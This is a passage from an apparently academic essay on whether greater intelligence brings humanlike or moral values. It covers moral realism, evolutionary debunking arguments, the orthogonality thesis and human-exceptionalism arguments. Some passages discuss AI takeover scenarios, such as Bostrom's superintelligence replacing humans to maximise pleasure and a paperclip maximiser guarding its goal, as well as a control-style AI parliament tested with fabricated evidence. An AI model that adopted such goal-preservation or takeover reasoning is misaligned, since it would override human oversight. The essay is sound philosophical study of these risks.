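Kanazawa and Fontaine also mention that criminals have lower test scores on average than the rest of the population, which people often cite as evidence that intelligence and morality are linked. They explain this without appealing to conscience, suggesting that men with low scores may be less able to compete for money and status by modern means, such as a well-paid job, and less likely to understand what police and courts will do to them. A lawyer who could earn a robber's takings in an afternoon has little reason to rob anyone, even if she doesn't care about the victims.

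Income and schooling make the figures hard to interpret. Poor children tend to do worse on tests and also have more reasons to steal, so poverty alone could produce a correlation between low scores and crime. But subtracting the effects of income and schooling could also remove part of intelligence's real effect. If intelligence helps people finish school, and finishing school keeps them out of prison, then intelligence does reduce crime, though through schools and employers, which a species on another planet might not have.

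Crime figures also leave out criminals who were too clever to get caught, and they leave out harm that was legal, as slave trading once was.

### A narrow range of minds

All this human evidence comes from people within a narrow range of intelligence. Only three of Kanazawa and Fontaine's 68 subjects had estimated IQs below 100. A narrow range usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If intelligence and generosity had a correlation of 0.5 in the population as a whole, and students varied only half as much in intelligence as that population, the correlation among students would be about 0.28. So a defender of premise 4 can fairly say that studies of students may understate the link.

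The same correction does not extend to other kinds of mind, because it assumes that the relationship stays the same outside the measured range. People with very different scores still have the same basic emotions, a long childhood and parents who looked after them. A relationship found among people may not hold for minds that lack these things.

Extending the trend upwards is just as risky. If 10 percent of people with average scores gave to charity, and the share rose by 40 percent with every standard deviation, then at seven standard deviations above the average, 105 percent of people would give. The trend has to bend before then. It could level off near 100 percent or at 20 percent, or turn downwards once a being no longer needed anyone's help. Figures from ordinary Swedes fit all three possibilities.

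### What a weak correlation is worth

Even so, a weak correlation is evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that intelligence generally tends to bring concern for others. You also think a positive link among people would have an 80 percent chance of appearing if this idea were true, and a 40 percent chance if it were false, since money and schooling could produce one anyway. Finding the link should then raise your probability from 20 to 33 percent. Among primates, however, brain size does not predict helping. If you think that result is two-thirds as likely if the idea is true as if it is false, your probability should fall to 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who trusted the twin comparison more would end up with a higher probability.

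Anyone who expects no link between intelligence and kindness in other species also needs to explain why one appears among people. The most plausible explanation is that most people already care about others to some extent, and intelligence makes them better at acting on that concern, for instance by noticing who needs help and working out what would be useful. In that case, intelligence would make a being's existing concern more effective but would not create concern in a being that had none. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among people who feel little empathy, the more intelligent treat others any better when they have nothing to gain.

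## Would better reasoning lead to the same values?

Premise 4 of the argument from the human case, that human intelligence helps to explain human values, can be read another way. Perhaps some things really are right and others wrong, intelligent beings can work out which, and human moral progress consists of people doing so. On this view, people turned against slavery for much the same reason that they stopped believing the Sun goes round the Earth. It would then not matter that humans had long childhoods or traded favours, because a species of solitary hunters would reach the same moral conclusions once it had thought hard enough, just as it would find the same prime numbers.

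This view depends on moral realism, which holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Its defenders often compare morality with mathematics. People have discovered a great deal about numbers without seeing or touching one. Natural selection gave our ancestors brains that helped them find food and mates, and those brains turned out to be capable of calculus. Realists say the same general ability lets us see that Parfit's man is mistaken not to care about pain on a future Tuesday. A mind far cleverer than ours would know much more mathematics, and it would be strange if morality were the one subject it failed to grasp.

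De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, defend one moral truth, that everyone's welfare matters equally. Crisp (2025), in a response with the same title, sets out their reasoning. The ability to reason helps animals survive, which explains why humans have it. Once they have it, they can also use it to grasp truths that don't help them survive. If pure thought is enough to show that everyone's welfare matters equally, we should expect rational beings to converge on this principle, other things being equal. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find signs of convergence among leading Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers.

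Intelligence makes beings good in this way only if moral truths exist, intelligent beings can find them, and finding them changes what those beings want. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order, because philosophers dispute each one. Someone who gave each condition a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together a 34 percent chance. One blogger who defends the view is 85 percent confident of moral realism but gives the orthogonality thesis about even odds, which implies a roughly 59 percent chance that the other two conditions hold if moral realism is true.

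Even if all three parts are true, intelligent beings would end up with correct values, which need not be humanlike. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which, if pleasure is the only good, a superintelligence that knew this would want to rearrange all matter to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would replace humans because their brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and a hundred billion other galaxies are used to produce pleasure. Anyone who finds the realist view reassuring is also assuming that the moral truth is fairly close to what humans already believe.

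### Humans raised like bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people who grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women would then feel a solemn duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These people could be intelligent, even excellent mathematicians, and still feel guilty about sparing a daughter.

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) develops a similar worry into an argument against realism. She begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures inclined to think the opposite would have left few descendants. Selection influenced our values indirectly, by shaping basic inclinations that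 we share with other animals and that then shaped our considered judgements. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. Street argues that if humans had evolved like lions, our considered moral views would have been different too.

Realists have to explain how evolution's influence on our values is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would arrive only by extraordinary luck. Realists might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, together with the facts. If evolution has distorted most of these judgements, those used as the test are no more reliable than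 the one being tested.

Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one explains the evidence better. People pull their hands away from hot surfaces because this reflex helped their ancestors survive. Likewise, the judgement that one should return a favour prompted our ancestors to return favours, which helped them reproduce. This explains why the judgement spread, whether or not it is true.

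Street concludes that realism is false and that truths about value depend on the attitudes of the beings who do the valuing. If she is right, better reasoning would lead each species to the values that fit best with its own starting point, not to the same values. After long reflection, the bee-people might be even more certain that mothers should kill their fertile daughters.

### How realists reply

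Some realists defend the idea that evolution tracked moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it all fail. Others reply that Street's argument proves too much, because evolution also shaped our judgements about what counts as a good reason to believe something (*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, 2011). If the argument shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it seems to show the same about reasons for belief, which is much harder to accept. The two cases differ, since an ancestor who wrongly believed that no leopard was nearby might be eaten, whereas nothing comparable happened to one who was wrong about whether strangers matter. But this difference supports our beliefs about leopards more than it supports our abstract standards of evidence, so the reply still has some force.

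A third reply starts from a moral claim that few people doubt, for example that pain is usually bad for whoever feels it. If this is true, evolution led us to the truth without selecting for true moral beliefs. Pain tends to accompany injury, so selection made animals avoid pain, and they ended up avoiding something that really is bad. This could explain how evolved creatures came to be right about their own pain, but not how they would discover that a stranger's pain matters too.

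De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to fill this gap with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's reply to Darwin. Sidgwick said that the bee example casts doubt on particular duties, such as those of parents to their children, but not on the abstract principle that everyone's welfare matters equally. Evolution easily explains why parents favour their own children, but we would not expect it to produce equal concern for everyone, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that our belief in the abstract principle comes from reason. Sidgwick also thought that pure self-interest seemed as rational as universal benevolence, and he could not resolve the conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the same argument to resolve it in favour of benevolence, because they think the evolutionary explanation undermines only self-interest.

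Crisp objects that evolution would not produce pure egoism either. It favours animals that care about themselves and their relatives, so an egoist could use the same defence. The religious traditions that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite also don't contain quite the principle they need, because most base duties on social roles or reciprocity, and many approve of some self-love. Crisp has nevertheless moved closer to their conclusion. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish, and only the first group seems irrational to him. But he also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when equally capable colleagues disagree with them. If he is right, the people who have reasoned most carefully about morality cannot justifiably say that reasoning leads to one answer.

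Kahane (2014) raises a deeper problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. A principle of promoting welfare is useless unless we know what welfare is, and the conviction that suffering is bad looks like a belief evolution would have given us whether or not it was true. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's own children, it also discredits this conviction. Kahane argues that if the conviction can be defended, the case against partiality fails.

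*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay from an online forum, tries to avoid this problem by claiming that we experience the goodness of pleasant feelings directly and can be more certain of it than of physics. It adds that separate selves are an illusion, so a superintelligent being would see no reason to care more about its own feelings than anyone else's. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked why anger and a sense of fairness should not count too, since people also feel those directly. He also asked how better memory or faster thought would settle a dispute in which philosophers simply assert different things.

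The comparison with mathematics is weakest on Shulman's second question. Mathematicians can usually settle a disagreement with a proof, and an engineer's miscalculation may cause a bridge to collapse. Arithmetic also has no close variants, as Minsky pointed out, whereas a species could prosper with a slightly different morality from ours.

### What the evolutionary explanation does to the human example

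Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) explains this kind of argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

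The argument from the human case has a similar problem even if every human value is correct. Suppose you wonder whether intelligence discovers moral truths, and you notice that humans believe parents should look after their children. Evolution would very probably have produced this belief whether or not intelligence discovers moral truths. If the chance was 95 percent either way, the belief is no evidence on the question.

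Values that evolution was unlikely to produce are better evidence. Suppose concern for people on the other side of the world had a 40 percent chance of becoming widespread if intelligence finds moral truths, and a 20 percent chance otherwise, since religion or trade might have spread it anyway. Someone who started with even odds should be 67 percent confident that intelligence finds moral truths after seeing this concern become widespread. If evolved goodwill extends to strangers as easily as some researchers think, the two chances are closer together and the evidence is weaker. The most useful evidence therefore comes from values that many people hold only weakly, such as concern for distant strangers and for farmed animals.

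### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Internalists in moral philosophy think nobody can sincerely believe an action is wrong without being at least somewhat reluctant to do it. Externalists disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that moral knowledge might fail to change behaviour on either view. Many people believe they should give more to charity and still don't, as an externalist would expect. If internalists are right, people may avoid learning what morality requires in case it makes them want to give up something they enjoy. This may be why people dislike lectures about charity.

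Bostrom thinks a strong enough standing desire could override an agent's beliefs, as when a smoker's craving outweighs her belief that she ought to stop. He adds that an agent that plans very well might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts, or might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

Some realists reply that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing desires into them, so developers could not simply install the overriding desire that Bostrom describes. These realists also point out that some people have reasoned their way out of feelings of disgust that evolution gave them. But training can produce a strong desire that nobody wrote down, just as evolution produced human desires, and few people have reasoned themselves out of jealousy. People who do overcome disgust usually have some other concern, such as fairness to the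 people who disgust them, that gives them a reason to try.

Intelligent psychopaths seem to be a counterexample to the realist view, since they can understand moral arguments without being moved by them. Realists can answer that psychopaths are not perfectly rational, or that they have not fully worked through the argument. That may be true, but realists could say the same of any actual person, so no actual person could count as evidence against the theory.

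Häggström describes how an agent might reflect on its goal and keep it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips each would produce. It will therefore nearly always keep its goal. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful being promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return.

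The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which his opponents deny.

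### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a common argument about the dangers of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, the all-round ability that humans have, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

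Müller and Cannon point to humans as evidence that general intelligence includes the ability to question goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it matters more for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also imagine a program so good at Go that it considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board could not also conclude that people should keep their promises, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

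Häggström replies that the program could consider these ideas, just as it could consider the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese. Intelligence helps a mind reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so the program's response depends on whether the moral claims are true, and in what sense. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone might not be bad. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway. Häggström thinks the program would change its mind only if there were an objective kind of badness that motivated anyone who understood it.

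The chess example also shows less than Müller and Cannon need. The adult already cares about the child's enjoyment, so she is weighing one of her goals against another. This resembles Street's account of moral reflection, in which people judge some of their values by their other values. Humans have many goals and, as Bostrom notes, often do not know exactly what they are, so they have a lot to reflect on. A mind with a single clear goal would have no other goal to weigh it against. Human reflection therefore shows that some intelligent beings revise their goals, but not that they would reach the same values from any starting point.

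Müller and Cannon are right that anyone who expects a superintelligence to understand ethics better than we do but ignore it has to explain why. They consider two explanations, that no goal is better than any other and that moral insight does not always motivate a being to act on it. They say that people who warn about AI need to argue for one of these rather than assume it.

### Was abolition a discovery?

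The history of slavery might show whether people discover moral truths. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery might have lasted much longer if a particular group of people had not campaigned against it. In the Forethought essay, he and Moorhouse ask more generally whether the spread of liberal values is a sign that people are getting closer to the truth.

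Values have converged to some extent. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, shows people moving from traditional to more secular values as their societies industrialise. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give three explanations that do not involve moral discovery. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to win wars and industrialise first. They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when economies change. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

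They also point out a kind of selection effect: modern people judge the past by modern values, so history will seem to them to have moved in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, its historians might now be describing the steady moral progress that led to their society.

Independent discoveries would be much better evidence. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, which suggests that it was there to be found. Many countries, by contrast, abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Suppose a society has an 80 percent chance of abolishing slavery if people can discover that slavery is wrong, and a 40 percent chance if they cannot. Five societies would be 32 times as likely to all abolish it independently if people can make that discovery. If one society abolished it and forced the other four to follow, that outcome would be only twice as likely.

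Pressure can change what people believe as well as what they do. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone who knew only what Mormons and other Americans believe today might take their agreement as a sign that both groups had reasoned their way to it.

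Many past improvements also came about because the victims protested, went on strike or persuaded others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that chickens can do none of these things, and that people kill about 200 million of them a day. If moral progress came mainly from reasoning, it would probably depend less on whether the victims could organise. But the evidence does not rule out that people were discovering moral truths. Enslaved people who resisted also made others aware of facts and arguments that slaveholders preferred to ignore, and it can take a political movement to get most people to listen to something true.

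Agreement today is a poor guide to whether people would still agree after reflecting for much longer. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Most people now value health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, but they may want them for different ends. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences were best.

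MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to converge on the same values if moral realism is true, but they expect the true morality to seem so strange that many would not want to follow it. If realism is false, they see little reason for people with different starting points to end up with exactly the same values. They still think convergence is possible, since evolution has produced wings several times even though wings are a tiny fraction of possible body parts. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent, partly because people who never agree might still trade, so that each gets much of what they value.

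### Choosing values for an AI

This is a practical problem for anyone who has to decide what values an AI should have. A common answer is to give it human preferences, but Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sadists. They also note that philosophers have used evolutionary arguments against several more respectable values, including the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Developers might try to remove whatever evolution had distorted, but they would have to rely on moral judgements that evolution might also have distorted. Telling the AI to do whatever is truly right would not avoid the difficulty, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement. Dale and Saad consider arguments that discredit all human values at once the least plausible, but think narrower ones could still change which values developers ought to choose.

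An AI might also come across these arguments itself. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide them from a capable system, which might notice that they were missing and infer that somebody had something to hide. Teaching a system to respond to the arguments is risky too. If it learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species, on the grounds that such favouritism came from tribal instincts, it might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err towards changing their values too little, provided people can correct them later, because accepting a bad argument could be catastrophic. If a system failed to respond to a good argument, there would usually be time to fix the mistake.

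One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In an example used to illustrate it, developers train three copies of a language model, one as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The developers show all three fabricated evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. They then ask the models to vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person is imaginary. A single vote against would stop the killing. But three copies of one model have learned from the same human writing and could share the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote would be much weaker evidence than agreement among minds that had developed separately.

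## Arguments from human exceptionalism and their weak points

The argument from the human case treats humans as one example of an intelligent species. Some people think humans deserve more weight than a single example usually gets, because they stand at the top of the animal kingdom, because nobody has met any other general intelligence, or because human minds differ in kind from every other mind on Earth. Others define "intelligence" to include human habits and then conclude that intelligent beings have them. These are separate reasons to expect humanlike values elsewhere, and each has a different problem.

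### The argument from rank

In the eighteenth century Carl Linnaeus, the founder of biological classification, put humans, apes and monkeys in an order he called the primates, to give them first rank. He named our species *Homo sapiens*, the wise man. Harvard Gazette's *Human exceptionalism is at the root of the ecological crisis* (2025), a report of a talk by the primatologist Christine Webb, traces this sense of superiority through religion, literature and science.

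The argument from rank has two premises: humans are at the top of the scale of intelligence, and the traits of whatever is at the top are signs of high intelligence. On these premises, if humans have consciences, then a conscience is a sign of high intelligence, and a more intelligent being should have one too.

Bostrom gives the best support for the first premise, though he does not draw the conclusion. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay, he argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. But in his 2014 book of the same name, he used our position as a reason for modesty. He calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth), and he thinks we have this role because we got there first.

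The first species to build a civilisation will be close to the minimum intelligence needed for one if evolution improves brains slowly and culture develops much faster. Suppose a lineage's intelligence rises by one point every 100,000 years, a species needs 100 points to start a civilisation, and it then takes 50,000 years to build telescopes. The first species with telescopes will have about 100.5 points, even if brains with 1,000 points are possible. Similarly, the first aeroplane was probably close to the minimum needed for flight. Someone who had seen only that aeroplane might have wrongly concluded that all flying machines have cloth wings and that better ones would have finer cloth.

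The physicist David Deutsch (2019) gives a reason to think that humans are somewhat above the minimum. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that our ancestors could already think hundreds of thousands of years ago but invented almost nothing because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Meanwhile, natural selection kept improving their memory, because culture was so useful to those who could preserve it. If so, our species may have passed the threshold long before it built a civilisation. This would help the argument from rank only if there were little room for improvement above us, which is roughly what Deutsch believes for other reasons.

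The second premise has a different weakness, because it applies to traits people deplore as well as those they admire. *What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) points out that humans are unusually good at guessing what others believe, which makes them unusually good at lying and allows for cult leaders, which chimpanzees and dogs do not have. People have also used moral reasoning to justify war and genocide. By this argument, such deception and justifications would be signs of high intelligence, as cruelty would.

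Among the primates and crows that researchers have tested, the cleverest species were not reliably the most helpful, so there is no clear trend to extend to beings more intelligent than humans. A defender could otherwise argue that, even if humans are the least intelligent of all possible civilisation-builders, they are far more intelligent than other animals, and that the trend from those animals to humans would continue in more intelligent beings.

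### The argument from the only instance

Before AI, every known general intelligence had emotions, consciousness and some sense of right and wrong. If what is true of every known case is probably true of the next, any other general intelligence will probably have them too. This argument does not depend on humans ranking near the top of any scale.

The world's more than eight billion people provide much less evidence about the values of intelligent beings in general than their number suggests. If eight billion independent cases all agreed, Laplace's rule would give a chance of about one in eight billion that the next would differ. But people are not independent cases. They share their ancestry, have the same kind of body, and develop in the same way. Everyone who lived long enough to be called intelligent was also looked after as a baby, because a baby whom nobody feeds will die.

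Statisticians treat such a sample of *n* cases as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* measures how closely the cases resemble one another for shared reasons, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Eight billion people are equivalent to two independent cases if *r* is 0.5, and to 1.1 if it is 0.9. These values of *r* are invented, but the true value is presumably close to 1 for traits that nearly all humans inherit. By Laplace's rule, one case gives a 67 percent chance that the next will agree, and two agreeing cases give 75 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often minds like ours have arisen separately, and Deutsch calls our ancestors "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe".

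The pattern also has exceptions for morality, since some psychopaths are highly intelligent. It holds better for consciousness. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, his conversation with Deutsch, the writer Sam Harris finds it plausible that anything as intelligent as a human would be conscious. But he adds that nobody understands what consciousness is, so people might build a superintelligence that has none.

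Deutsch is a bolder defender, and he does not rely on counting people. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he tells the psychologist Steven Pinker that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) would inevitably have experiences. He argues that brains only compute, and that a sufficiently powerful computer can simulate any physical process, including the effects of hormones. In *Star Trek*, the android Data gains emotions from an "emotion chip", but Deutsch objects that the chip could contain only more circuitry of the sort Data already had. He also thinks that a person whose neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon chips would not notice.

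Pinker replies that an outside observer would not notice, but that for the person it might be like falling asleep. Experience may depend on what brains are made of, and he thinks nobody will ever be able to settle this. Even if Deutsch is right, his example of a machine that copies a human brain piece by piece would show only that silicon can have feelings, not that a mind with a completely different design must have them.

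### Universal explainers

In Naval's *David Deutsch*, an interview, Deutsch says that every animal is exceptional in some way. One bird flies faster than any other, and another flies higher. But he thinks humans are unique in a way that matters more. According to the essay *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, his book *The Beginning of Infinity* claims that humans can explain anything that can be explained. His argument that this includes morality has three premises:

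1. Given the right program and enough time and memory, a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can. Human brains are universal computers, and so are laptops.
2. All thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by making guesses and criticising them. Humans have a program that does this.
3. Morality is a kind of knowledge, and people improve it by the same process.

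It follows that any thinking being can improve its moral knowledge without limit. If so, intelligence and values would be connected in aliens and machines too. A species of solitary hunters might begin with terrible values, but it could correct them. It also follows that no mind could be to humans as humans are to insects. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but Deutsch expects people to gain the same advantages from technology. He even suspects that a chimpanzee's brain is large enough to run the program, if a surgeon could somehow install it.

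One objection to Deutsch's theory is that many people seem unable to understand subjects such as quantum computing. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised it, Deutsch answered that a limitation shared by a large part of the population must lie in people's software, not their hardware. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because he can attribute almost any failure to the wrong software. The essay on universal explainers distinguishes being able to carry out every step of a computation from understanding it. Its author knew enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn every operation a computer needs, but would have had no idea what any of it was for.

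The objection about goals matters more for the argument from the human case. Deutsch thinks a creative mind cannot have fixed goals. His example is a machine built in 1900 to find a way to produce unlimited electricity. If its builders had limited it to the ideas that seemed relevant, it would never have considered uranium or invented nuclear power. Pinker accepts that such a machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asks why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch replies that it would have to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that choosing requires values it can change.

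This reply does not seem to be enough. A machine that wanted only cheap electricity could compare steam with sunlight by estimating the cost of each, constantly changing its instrumental goals while keeping its final goal. Deutsch's examples of people who overcome their inborn desires are better evidence. Some people choose lifelong celibacy, and parachutists turn a fear of heights into a source of pleasure. These people seem to acquire new final goals, which shows that a thinker can change what it wants, but the change could be for the worse.

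Deutsch concedes much of this when Harris presses him. Harris asks whether any deep principle prevents people from building an AI with monstrous aims, and Deutsch says no, adding that people have done similar things before. His account of prehistory also makes it harder to argue that intelligence brings kindness. He thinks early humans could think as well as we do, yet lived for thousands of centuries in societies that used punishment to suppress every new idea. He calls them "monstrously inhuman" in the content of their thoughts. In his view, a culture that tolerated criticism rescued people, but it became firmly established only with the Enlightenment. So universal explainers can improve their morals, but did not do so for most of their known history.

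### Human and animal minds

Psychologists have used experiments to look for a difference in kind between human and animal minds. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject Charles Darwin's view that the two differ only in degree. They accept that animals learn about what they can perceive in much the same way as humans do, but they think only humans can recognise that two relationships are alike when the things involved look different. For example, young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues believe this ability underlies much of human language and logic, as well as ideas about things nobody can see, such as forces and other people's beliefs.

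Animals pass what looks like a simple test of whether they understand sameness. An ape that is shown two identical objects, AA, and rewarded for choosing a similar relationship can learn to pick BB over CD. Penn and colleagues reply that the ape may only be judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were alike, but did no better than chance when they differed.

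Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this odd pattern, though the result comes from only two baboons. Identical icons have an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to distinguish from zero.

In *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, Bownds (2008) describes the response from other researchers as mainly vigorous opposition. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might do better if they had the experiences that prepare children for this kind of thinking. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that animals cannot reason in this way but asks whether language and other external symbols explain the difference. Gentner and Christie (2008) take the middle position that an inborn ability to compare relationships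 and a system of symbols strengthen each other.

If Penn and colleagues are right, only humans can recognise that a stranger's relationship to her daughter is like their relationship to their own children. But a kidnapper makes the same comparison when he decides how much ransom to demand, so this ability does not guarantee concern for others.

Many researchers instead see a continuum between humans and other animals. Penn and colleagues count the primatologist Frans de Waal among those who think traits such as culture and complex tool use are less unique to humans than people once believed. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that culture makes the gap look larger than it is. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for it, so he thinks cultures gradually shaped letters to suit eyes that had evolved to see natural scenes. He thinks the same happened with speech and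 music, which would mean humans needed little new brain machinery for either.

The argument from the human case gains little whether human minds differ from animal minds in degree or in kind. If they are on a continuum with the minds of apes and crows, then experiments on animals are evidence about intelligence in general, and those experiments show little sign that intelligence produces kindness. If human minds are of a new kind, the experiments matter less, but humans are then the only known example of that kind to generalise from.

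### The human measuring rod

People often judge how intelligent a being is by how well it does the things humans do well. This easily leads them to think that language, foresight and a conscience are all parts of intelligence, so that a being without them would not really be intelligent. Webb's book *The Arrogant Ape* (2025) criticizes this habit. In her Harvard talk, she said other species will inevitably look inferior when people measure them with "a ruler made for humans".

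*We're Not So Special*, Sunstein's review of the book, describes some of Webb's examples. Children can recognise themselves in a mirror by the age of three, and almost no other species can. But dogs depend more on smell than on sight, and they can tell their own scent from that of other dogs. Captive chimpanzees have seemed unwilling to share in laboratory tests, whereas wild ones share meat, honey and tools. This is a good reason for caution about the experiments on helpfulness in the previous sections, since they tested captive animals. Webb also watched chimpanzees follow, groom and hug a female whose infant was stillborn, and she interprets this as an attempt to console the mother.

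Webb thinks species are too different to rank on one scale, and that the useful question about each is what it can do. She does not conclude that animals deserve respect because they resemble us. But some comparisons hold even when the measure changes. Humans are poor at echolocation, for example, yet they have built sonar. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals across many environments also removes most of the bias toward humans, because the definition does not mention them. Some bias remains because someone has to choose the environments, and a set of tests in the open sea would favour dolphins.

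The best defence of using humans as the measure of intelligence is that people have to start with some example, and humans are the one everybody accepts. This is a good reason to look at humans when deciding what to test, but not to make morality part of what "intelligent" means, since premise 4 would then be true only by definition.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people link intelligence with morality. They registered their plans in advance and ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, recruiting in the UK for the main experiments. In one study, each participant read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whom experts had rated as extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. Participants who read that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent also expected him or it to be more moral. They also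 inferred intelligence from morality, and thought an immoral Tom was particularly unintelligent.

In another study, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI twice, before and after a breakthrough. The breakthrough was either a pill that raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman or an advance in machine learning that did the same for OmegaAI. Participants expected the change to make the AI more moral, and Tom too, but to a smaller degree.

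Participants might have meant only that a cleverer being would know more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore told participants in later studies that "intelligence" meant the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. They also asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence covered understanding moral rules, predicting which actions would have bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was wrong. Motivation covered wanting to help others, avoid harm and be fair. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both, but competence more. When a breakthrough suddenly raised intelligence, the expected rise in motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom.

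In the final study, participants directly estimated how much a breakthrough would change each trait, and they again expected both competence and motivation to rise. They thought the more intelligent being would be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the nine studies, perhaps because people expected a more intelligent AI to have better intentions but more power to do harm.

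The participants therefore made much the same inference as the argument from the human case, even under a definition of intelligence that gave them no reason to. This helps explain why the argument seems natural, but it does not show that its conclusion is false. The studies also used short written descriptions, and people may reason differently about systems they have interacted with. People do not always make this inference, either. Myers and Everett cite earlier research in which people seemed less moral when brain technology gave them superhuman intelligence. They suggest asking the same questions about animals and hypothetical aliens. That would help show whether people expect any intelligent being to be good, or expect AI to be good because they assume its developers intended it to be.

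### Are humans still the most intelligent beings known?

Premise 1 of the argument from the human case, that humans are the most intelligent beings known, used to need little defence. Even Changizi, who thinks people overrate human intelligence, expected AI to be centuries away, a forecast that now looks wrong.

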